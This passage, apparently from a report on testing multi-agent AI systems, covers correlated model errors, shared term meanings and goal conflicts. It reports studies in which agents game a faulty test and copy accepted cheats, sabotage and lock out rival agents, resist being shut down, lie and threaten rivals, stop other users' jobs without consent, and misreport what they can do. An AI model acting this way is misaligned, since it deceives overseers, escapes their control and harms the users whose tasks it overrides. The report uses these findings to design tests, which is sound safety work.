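Newer measurements show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

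Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation, ρ, was 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some items were ambiguous, so part of that 9.1% is a difference of opinion. But on a task with fixed answers, the nine votes were worth only 2.0 independent votes. Rewording the prompt or raising the models' randomness setting barely changed the result.

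### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also become more alike by working together. In a simulated hiring team described in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one biased agent made others biased, and they stayed biased after the researchers removed that agent. This is a problem for any plan that assumes an agent will follow rules as well among other agents as it did alone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled submissions "accepted" if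 they passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheat may have spread because agents took the label as permission, or because they learned a working method from the record. Vaid's results suggest both. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated.

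Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, and none of it was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the networks that worked on a different problem, no agent besides the planted one cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Warnings worked if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Replacing the agent also helped. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's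 notes, 39% cheated.

Most of these agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the numbers don't show how often cheating would start and spread in a company. Other OpenAI models and two open-weight models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, so an owner has to test the model it uses.

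### Running the tests

A test of independence has four steps:

1. Start all the agents at the same moment, many times over.
2. In some runs, give them all the same surprise, such as a supplier's failure, a full queue or a misleading message.
3. Measure how often they make the same choice or the same mistake.
4. Repeat the runs with a mixture of models.

The surprises play the same role as the power cut did for the robotaxis. The tester should also shuffle the order of the options, as Sinishaw and colleagues did. Otherwise, a habit of picking the first option could be mistaken for coordination.

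For choices, the tester can compare the logged variance in how many agents make the same choice each minute with the variance expected from independent agents. Suppose 20 agents each ask a person for help in 10% of simulated minutes. If they acted independently, the number of requests per minute would have a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the logged variance is 18, the ratio is 10, and the pairwise correlation ρ is (10 − 1)/19, or about 0.47. The owner also needs a statement about the peak number of requests, such as "In 200 simultaneous starts, no more than six agents ask for help in the same minute."

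To test whether its three reviewers make the same mistakes, the retailer can give them 1,000 old refund claims whose correct outcome it knows and count how often the majority is wrong. If each reviewer errs on 10% of claims, it should find about 28 wrong votes if the errors are independent and 100 if the reviewers always err together. If it finds 70, the vote has an error rate of about 7%, whatever each reviewer scored alone.

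When nobody knows the correct outcomes, Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving the models each claim in two opposite forms, such as "the customer returned the coat on time" and "the customer returned the coat late". A model that accepts both forms must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error. This test gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept only the false form.

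To test whether rule-breaking spreads, the retailer can add to the reviewers' shared log one refund that broke the rules and went through, then compare their next decisions with those of reviewers that saw a clean log. It should repeat the test with the refund marked "rejected", and again with the rejected entry deleted, because Vaid's experiments don't establish whether deleting a rejected cheat stops other agents from copying it.

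### How far mixing models helps

Mixing different agents can help a great deal. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and personas did better in votes and debates than 16 identical ones. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately from one specification made many of the same mistakes. They collected 48 programs from coding agents that differed in model, software or programming language, and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

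Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. If the retailer's refund policy doesn't specify whether the "30 days" start at purchase or delivery, adding another company's model won't resolve the ambiguity.

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the smaller panel was worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel.

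Lower correlation may also help less than it seems to. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. In the refund example, the same cut in correlation would reduce the share of invalid claims that get past both agents from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the checker's error rate would reduce it to 1.9%.

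Adding a weaker model can make a panel more independent and still lower the quality of its vote. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, which raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 93.3% without the small models. Voting also can't correct a question that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems.

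The retailer should therefore test reviewers on its own claims and choose those that are least often wrong on the same ones. It should also add a check that doesn't use a language model, such as a conventional program that confirms that an order exists and hasn't already been refunded.

Some remedies for shared choices are cheaper than buying several models. Each agent can add its own number to a branch name and wait a random time before it retries a request. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on rules for using the system. An owner can also give agents different information. With 20 agents in the road game, warning five and giving the rest yesterday's travel times produced an average of 65 minutes, compared with 71 when all 20 got the travel times and 95 when all got the warning. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different models, so it is still unknown whether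 mixing them would have balanced the roads.

Mixing models also has a drawback. Copies of one model often settle on the same convention without discussing it, which helps when they fill in the same records. An owner that replaces some copies with other models has more reason to check that its agents still use words the same way.

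## Testing whether agents mean the same thing

The fictional retailer's refunds agent had marked forty damaged coats "available", so the reordering agent didn't replace them. Each agent had used the word correctly by its own definition, so neither reported an error. Asking each team whether its agent uses the word correctly wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because both would answer yes.

### Writing the definitions down

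In computing, an ontology is a description of the kinds of things that programs deal with, their properties and how they are related. Its definitions are often exact enough for a program to apply. The retailer's ontology might include this one:

InStock(p) ⇔ OnShelf(p) ∧ FitToSell(p) ∧ ¬Reserved(p)

A product is in stock exactly when it is on a shelf, fit to sell and not reserved for a customer. So a damaged coat isn't in stock, whichever agent is counting.

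In the early 1990s, researchers designed KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) so that programs from different teams could exchange requests. A KQML message kept its purpose, such as asking or telling, separate from its content, and had a field for naming the ontology that the content used. FIPA, a standards body for software agents, later put the same field in its own language, along with a standard "not understood" reply, so a program that didn't know the ontology could refuse a message instead of guessing. FIPA let senders leave the field empty if all the agents already shared an ontology, and a tester would want to check whether they did.

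Naming an ontology doesn't prove that the sender follows it. A refunds agent could name the retailer's ontology in every message and still call a returned coat "in stock" before anyone had inspected it. Somebody also has to write the definitions, keep them up to date and persuade every team to use them.

Language-model agents can often work out from context what an unfamiliar term means, so they seem to need such testing less. But they first have to notice that the meaning is uncertain. "In stock" looks clear, so an agent has little reason to ask what it means.

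### What MCP and A2A leave open

Two newer standards cover much of what language-model agents send and receive. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools such as databases. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A.

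Both standards mainly fix the form of a message. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a tool's provider to publish a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields an answer must contain and the type of each. In one example, a weather tool's answer must include the temperature as a number, so a program can reject an answer that omits it or gives it as text.

The unit, however, appears only in a free-text note, "Temperature in celsius", which a schema check does not test. Another example on the same page gives the temperature in New York as 72°F. If a tool put 72 in the temperature field, the answer would pass the check, and an agent that trusted the note would read it as 72°C, which is higher than any air temperature on record.

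MCP does address ambiguity in tool names. If two providers each offer a tool called "search", the specification recommends adding something to the names to tell them apart. This stops an agent from calling the wrong tool, but the agent can still misread a word that means different things in different tools' answers.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines terms for the progress of a task, such as "completed", which means that the task finished successfully. But the specification can't define success for every task, and it lets agents send any structured data. Agents describe their skills to one another in ordinary prose and keywords. As Ghumare explains, A2A also assumes that an agent can't see another's tools, memory, model or plans. The retailer's agent therefore couldn't inspect a supplier's agent to learn how it decides that something is in stock.

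Owners can fill this gap with A2A's extensions, which are optional additions to the protocol. Each extension can have its own identifier, a message can list the ones it uses, and an agent can refuse requests from clients that don't support an extension it requires. A group of retailers would still have to agree on their stock terms, but they could then publish them as an extension, which would do much the same job as KQML's ontology field.

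A2A is stricter about its own versions. A client must state which protocol version it uses, and an agent that doesn't support that version must return an error. Few companies apply a similar rule to the meanings of their own terms. In 2012, a trading firm lost a large sum after changing the meaning of a single value.

### One flag with two meanings

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes what went wrong. The software involved did not use AI.

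Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

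In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. To mark these orders, it reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then installed the new code on seven of SMARS's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. A "yes" in the flag now meant "use the new programme" on seven servers but still meant "run Power Peg" on the eighth.

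The exchange's programme began on 1 August. The eighth server received 212 customer orders with the flag set and kept sending small orders for each one. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders still used the flag in its new sense, so the rollback, normally a cautious step, left all eight servers interpreting it in the old sense.

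The SEC was mainly concerned with Knight's missing safeguards. A second person could have noticed the missed server, and staff could have acted on 97 automatic emails, sent before the market opened, about a Power Peg error. Knight also had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

Those safeguards were worth having, but Knight could have avoided the confusion more easily by giving the new flag a new name, which the old code would probably have ignored. Checking the format of the orders would not have caught the problem, because "yes" was a valid value on every server. To test the flag's meaning, an engineer could have connected each server to a simulated exchange and sent it one flagged order. Seven servers would have filled the order and stopped, while the eighth would have kept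 trading.

The retailer could make the same mistake by redefining "available" while one agent still has the old instructions. With language-model agents, the old meaning can also remain in saved notes, example conversations and summaries written by other agents. If the retailer has to change a definition, it is safer to introduce a new term and reject messages that use the old one.

### Agents that work for different owners

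*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which language-model agents acted for different people or organisations. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work to auctions. Each agent had its own documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The researchers used these runs to draw up a list of 20 kinds of failure, called A²-Failures.

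They found that nothing in the protocol reconciles what two agents believe or what they record. An agent could receive a fact in a message and still leave it out of its records. In one simulated cyberattack, an analyst agent worked out that the attack involved a machine called vpn-gw-2. The lead agent, which was covering this up, isolated vpn-gw-1 instead. The analyst objected and named the right machine in its written account, but entered vpn-gw-1 in the "contained_host" field.

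Shekkizhar and colleagues class this as a failure to act on a contradiction. The field's name may also have contributed, since it could mean either the machine the lead had isolated or the machine that needed isolating. If the analyst used the first meaning, its entry was correct.

Other agents made statements that were true only in a narrow sense. In several legal tasks, the lead agent reported that documents had not been provided, although another agent had them and the lead had never asked for them. The lead seems to have meant "not in my folder", but a client would probably think the documents couldn't be obtained. In another task, one of an agent's tools rejected two requests, and the agent then reported that it couldn't use the web. It did have web access and could have tried another tool.

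The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes redid calculations or compared a claim with records they already had. In a dispute over a $428 purchase, the agent holding the money noticed that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers, but it accepted the seller's claim that the delivery postcode matched the order. The seller's record showed a different postcode, so the buyer should have received a refund, but the agent kept the money on hold.

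A false claim that nobody checks can become part of a group's shared knowledge. In AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents work together, agents saved an invented contact list to a file and later treated it as fact. A schema couldn't have prevented this, because an invented name and address have the same form as real ones.

Agents can reconcile their records, though. In one negotiation over a cloud computing contract, the buyer's agent listed the dates, monthly spending and discount it was about to file and asked the seller's agent to point out any differences first. Their records matched. But the buyer's agent checked on its own initiative, and no rule required it to.

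Changing how messages travelled made no consistent difference to the results, which suggests that better delivery wouldn't solve these problems. Shekkizhar and colleagues present the study as evidence of which failures occur, not how often they occur. They relied partly on automatic tagging to search the records, so they could have missed an occasional check by an agent.

Agents that work for a single owner also misunderstand each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) attributes about a third of the failures in its sample to misalignment between agents. That category also includes ignoring messages, withholding information and not asking for clarification, so conflicting definitions probably account for a much smaller share.

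### Handing over work on a form

In a structured handoff, one agent passes work to another by filling in a form with fixed fields instead of writing a free-text message. A conventional program rejects the form if a field is missing or has the wrong type. Suppose the retailer's refunds agent has to give the reordering agent a product number, a quantity and a status for every batch of returns:

| What the refunds agent enters | Does the form catch the problem? |
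|---|---|
| No quantity | Yes |
| "About forty" as the quantity | Yes, because the field accepts only numbers |
| "Probably fine" as the status | Yes, if the form has a list of allowed values |
| "Available" for forty damaged coats | No |

In the last row, the refunds agent used an allowed value according to its own understanding of what the value means, so the program did not reject it. Two agents' code can also merge without conflicts and then fail because the agents understood a value differently.

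A limit on allowed values catches some misreadings. If a program rejects temperatures above 60°C, it will catch a Fahrenheit reading of 72 entered in a Celsius field. It won't catch a reading of 50°F, a cool day, because 50°C is plausible in a very hot place. Agents are also most likely to act on wrong readings that look reasonable.

Asking for facts works better than asking for a conclusion. The retailer could replace "status" with three fields: where the coat is, whether someone has inspected it, and whether it is damaged. The reordering agent could then apply its own definition of "available". Narrower questions leave less room for different answers, although "inspected" might still mean either that someone opened the parcel or that someone checked every seam.

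The form can also include a field for the source of a claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend adding such fields to agent protocols. If the refunds agent had to give the number of the warehouse's inspection record, a conventional program could look up the record and compare it with the form. Leaving this check to the reordering agent would be risky, given how the agents in the study behaved.

The retailer can test whether its agents check claims by planting a false one. In a simulated warehouse, the refunds agent reports that forty coats have passed inspection, while the inspection record lists them as damaged. The tester repeats this 50 times with different products and counts how often the reordering agent checks the record before treating the items as stock. If it rarely does, the retailer needs the program.

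### Labelling the same 200 products

To find out whether two agents mean the same thing by a term, a tester can have them apply it to the same examples. Suppose the retailer gives its reordering agent and its refunds agent the same 200 product records and asks each to label every product "in stock" or "not in stock" without seeing the other's answers.

| | Refunds agent: in stock | Refunds agent: not in stock |
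|---|---|---|
| Reordering agent: in stock | 110 | 25 |
| Reordering agent: not in stock | 5 | 60 |

They agree on 110 + 60 = 170 products, or 85%. But two agents that answered at random would also agree on some products. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each agent answers "in stock". A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The reordering agent labels 135 products (67.5%) as in stock, and the refunds agent labels 115 (57.5%). By chance, both would answer "in stock" for 0.675 × 0.575 = 38.8% of products and "not in stock" for 0.325 × 0.425 = 13.8%, so p_e is about 0.526. Kappa is then

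(0.85 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526) ≈ 0.68

A widely used scale calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, so a busy team might approve the pair at this point.

Of the 30 disagreements, 25 are about products that only the reordering agent calls "in stock". These are exactly the products in the sample that are in transit from a supplier, so the agents disagree about every product in transit. They agree on 97% of the other 175 products, with a kappa of 0.94, so the overall figure of 85% describes neither group well.

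The table gives some evidence of this before anyone looks up the products. If the disagreements were random slips, equally likely in either direction, a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen only about once in 3,000 tests. A split this uneven therefore suggests that one agent is using a broader definition. The definitions could also differ when the split is even, because each agent might include a category that the other leaves out.

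### Choosing examples and correcting the definitions

The tester found the problem because the sample included 25 products in transit. If only 1% of the retailer's products were in transit, a random sample of 200 would have a 13% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contained two or three, the disagreement would look like noise. The tester should therefore deliberately include awkward cases, such as products that are reserved, damaged, on display, in transit or waiting for inspection.

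The retailer can then write an assumption that a test can refute: "In a sample with at least 20 products of each kind, the two agents give the same label to at least 95% of every kind." With 20 products of a kind, this allows one disagreement. Even if the agents agree on all 20, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, so the retailer should use more examples for any kind where a mistake would be expensive.

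Each agent should also label the list twice. If the reordering agent matches its own earlier labels only 85% of the time, its disagreements with the refunds agent may not reflect different definitions. The warehouse manager should label the products too, because two agents can agree perfectly and both be wrong, especially if they use the same model.

It may be better to let each agent keep its own definition. The reordering agent needs to count coats in transit so that it doesn't order them again, while the refunds agent needs to leave them out because it might otherwise offer a customer a replacement that won't arrive for three weeks. The retailer should use two terms, such as "on the shelf" and "on order", and require each agent to use them when it passes on a number.

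The labelling test doesn't require access to an agent's internals, so the retailer could run it with a supplier's agent if the supplier agreed. The test needs repeating whenever someone changes a model, an instruction or a list of categories. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can drift until people can't follow it, and agents that have drifted that far may also be using old words in new ways.

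An agent can label stock correctly and still not use the definition when it acts. The reordering agent might label 300 coats as "on order" but treat them as ready for tomorrow's sale. The tester should therefore also simulate a sale that starts while the coats are still on a delivery lorry, and check whether the agent asks for an earlier delivery or does nothing.

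## Testing whether agents' goals can be met together

Agents can use every word in the same way and still have goals that clash. The assumption of compatible priorities can fail in three ways:

- Impossible goals: nothing the agents do could satisfy them all.
- Competing goals: all the agents could succeed, but they draw on the same money, time or files and may use them badly.
- Contradictory orders: two authorities give opposite instructions, and nobody has decided which to follow.

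An owner can often use arithmetic to find goals that can't all be met. When goals compete but can all be met, the owner needs to run the agents together to see whether they find a way to do it. When orders contradict each other, the owner needs a rule about who prevails and a test of whether everyone follows it.

### Checking goals on paper

Suppose the fictional retailer raises the reordering agent's target to 98% of products in stock and tells the cash agent to keep the value of all stock under £1.0 million. Each agent can follow its instruction when it runs alone. To find out whether both can succeed together, the retailer needs to know how much stock a 98% target requires.

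In this invented example, average sales between deliveries use up £600,000 of stock. The retailer also needs a reserve for products that sell faster than usual. If demand for each product follows a bell curve, then

stock = £600,000 + z × £292,000

Here £292,000 is the standard deviation of demand between deliveries, added up over all products, and z is the number of standard deviations the reserve covers. A 98% target requires a z of 2.05, so the retailer must hold £1.2 million of stock. The cash agent allows only £1.0 million, so the agents cannot meet both goals, however good they are.

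The owner can use the same formula to compare the options. A limit of £1.0 million keeps about 91% of products in stock, and £1.08 million keeps 95%. The £292,000 figure is an estimate, but both goals would be possible only if the true value were at least a third lower.

More generally, a set of goals is possible if some state of the world x satisfies

G₁(x) ∧ G₂(x) ∧ … ∧ Gₙ(x) ∧ F(x)

where each G is one agent's goal and F is everything the owner knows about how the quantities depend on one another. Checking the goals in pairs isn't enough, as the retailer's minimum bank balance showed. When there are dozens of goals, a program called a constraint solver can search for a solution and, if there is none, pick out a small group of goals that clash.

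Running the agents together would also reveal the retailer's problem, but not its cause. The reordering agent would keep placing orders, the cash agent would keep cancelling them, and the two teams might spend weeks improving software that already works. Checking the goals on paper can't handle a goal such as "keep customers happy" until someone decides how to measure it, and it shows only that a solution exists, not that the agents will reach it.

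### One program, three languages

In the experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, agents received incompatible goals and had to deal with them on their own. Three copies of one Claude model each had a virtual machine, and a fourth machine held a Python program. The researchers told one copy to move the program to Rust, another to Go, and the third to TypeScript. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

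With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked one another out of the machine, shut down one another's programs and disguised the software they used to do it.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to go on. It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

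With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. These figures don't appear in Anthropic's own text. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

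Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent ended the conflict by force and later reversed what it had done, and Anthropic counted those runs as truces. The owner of a live system would also care about the damage done before the truce.

The figure also doesn't measure how often deployed agents come into conflict. The researchers chose contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the shared machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The real deployment that inspired the experiment's design suggests that such conflicts do happen, but Anthropic doesn't describe that deployment.

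### Whether capability explains the truces

Anthropic doesn't expect the next upgrade to eliminate the problem, even though the older models kept fighting and the newer ones mostly settled. It notes that the Mythos models often locked others out before resolving anything, and that a more capable model can use force sooner. It suspects that a model's success depends partly on how consistently it considers the others' goals and likely reactions.

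The experiment can't settle this, because newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their ability. But other evidence suggests the same thing. A passage from Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*, describes agents that were supposed to solve maths problems. A fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They could all have finished their work, so they had less reason to fight than the agents in the language experiment. Yet the same model that nearly always reached a truce in that experiment didn't avoid conflict here.

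Training can change this behaviour in either direction. Anderson describes a simulated business in which Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared how safely models behaved alone and in teams, and found that the gap between the two showed no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. An owner should therefore test each new model on more than one kind of conflict.

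### A truce that drops an owner's instruction

In many of the truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead compared how well the program performed in each language, and the losers let the winner keep the program. The Rust agent had proposed this contest because it expected Rust to win, and it reminded itself in a note to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

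*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the delegation failed because two of the three users lost what they had asked for and had no say in it. Arguably, two of them had to lose anyway, and a performance test is a fairer way to choose than a lockout. But the user who asked for Go may have cared little about speed, perhaps because the people who will maintain the program know only Go. An agent that doesn't know the reason for its instruction isn't in a position to compromise on it.

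The contest was a good way to stop the damage but a poor way to choose a language. A tester should score these two functions separately by recording how much damage the agents did before they stopped and whether each owner learned of the conflict before its agent gave up the task. If one owner has all the agents, that owner could also approve a contest in advance and choose the measure that decides it.

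The retailer could write its assumption down: "When the cash agent and the reordering agent receive incompatible targets, neither reverses the other's actions more than once, and the owner hears about the conflict within ten minutes." It can test this by deliberately giving the two agents the £1.0 million limit and the 98% target in a simulated warehouse where neither can lock the other out. It should keep that restriction after release, since neither agent needs to lock the other out to do its job.

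### Goals that compete for a resource

When agents fail to meet goals that can be met together, the tester has to find out why. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving every user's request to one agent, called a coordinator, with giving each user a separate agent. If the coordinator can satisfy everyone, the goals can be met together, and the separate agents' failures have another cause. If the coordinator fails, the goals may be incompatible, or the coordinator may have done badly.

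One simulation was of a fully booked clinic. An urgent patient could get an appointment only if someone moved a routine patient, so the two competed for a slot even though both could have one. A case counted as a success if the urgent patient was booked by the deadline and the routine patient had a new appointment. Across 24 scenarios, coordinators based on Opus 5 succeeded in 84.3% of cases and teams in 70.5%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 74.2% and 65.3%.

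Missing information explained only part of this. When an Opus 5 team failed an urgent patient, it had usually offered a later day instead of moving another patient. The researchers then told every agent to accept no substitute for a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, well above the rates for coordinators without those instructions. The two patients' goals had been compatible nearly every time, but the agents had lacked a firm rule that the routine patient moves.

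In another simulation, 4 to 16 agents working for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams based on Opus 5 that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator and 7% for teams that couldn't communicate. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

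In the same simulation, agents based on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a tester who looked only at the group's total would have preferred the agents that did it. The tester should also record each owner's result.

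### Telephone features and radio networks

Telephone companies had to deal with clashing goals long before language models. Call waiting alerts a customer who is on the phone to a second call, while another service forwards calls when the line is busy. If a customer has both, the system can't both hold the second call on the line and forward it. Other clashes are harder to notice. Suppose a parent blocks calls to an expensive number, and a child then rings a friend whose phone forwards to it. The block checks only the number the child dialled, so the call goes through. Engineers named this problem feature interaction. Each feature works as its designers intended, but every new one could clash with any of the others.

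Mobile networks now have a version of the problem that more closely resembles a deployment of agents. The O-RAN standards let an operator combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. Programs called xApps adjust the network's settings within a few seconds or less, each with its own goal, such as saving energy or keeping calls connected. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) lists the O-RAN Alliance's three types of conflict, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

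| Type | In a radio network | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: two programs change the same setting | Both set the power of one transmitter | The reordering agent places an order and the cash agent cancels it |
| Indirect: they change different settings that affect the same thing | One tilts an antenna and another changes when phones switch masts, so both move the boundary between masts | The pricing agent changes prices and the reordering agent changes quantities, so both alter what is on the shelf |
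| Implicit: different goals clash in a way that isn't obvious | One saves energy by putting a transmitter to sleep, and another then struggles to keep calls connected | The refunds agent pays out quickly, the cash agent delays payments to suppliers, and deliveries arrive late |

A controller can catch a direct conflict before it acts, because both orders would change the same setting. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) explains that indirect conflicts require analysis after the programs have acted, and that implicit ones often require long monitoring of the whole network. An interaction map helps with direct and indirect conflicts but is less useful for implicit ones, since nobody knows in advance which entries to connect.

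Operators can't easily choose programs that don't clash, because the programs come from different suppliers, which typically don't share information with one another, as *QACM* (2024) notes. Researchers have therefore tested programs in a closed environment before deploying them. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a system that profiles each program in such an environment and estimates how severe its conflicts with others would be, but doesn't choose between their conflicting orders in a running network.

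The usual way to choose is to give one program priority and reject the others' orders, as in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025). In *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) simulated a controller that detects and resolves conflicts. The controller significantly improved the network's performance but slightly reduced its reliability. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025), however, criticises one such scheme as too simple. Somebody has to list in advance which settings belong together, and the controller has to predict the effect of each program's order before it can choose well. The retailer would have to do the same work if it gave its cash agent priority.

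### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. Because TCAS only gives advice, it isn't an agent in the sense used here, but the pilots faced the same problem as an agent that takes instructions from two sources.

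*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, gives the times of the events to the second. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, under Zurich air traffic control.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Russian crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Russian jet starts down. TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
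| 33 | The Russian copilot points out the advice to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells Zurich that it is making a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb faster |

The two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) had issued compatible instructions, but these conflicted with instructions from a controller who hadn't received the TCAS advice. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Russian crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet.

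That height suggests that either TCAS or the controller could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. The controller had not told the Boeing to leave 36,000 feet, so if its crew had stayed there, the Russian jet would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below.

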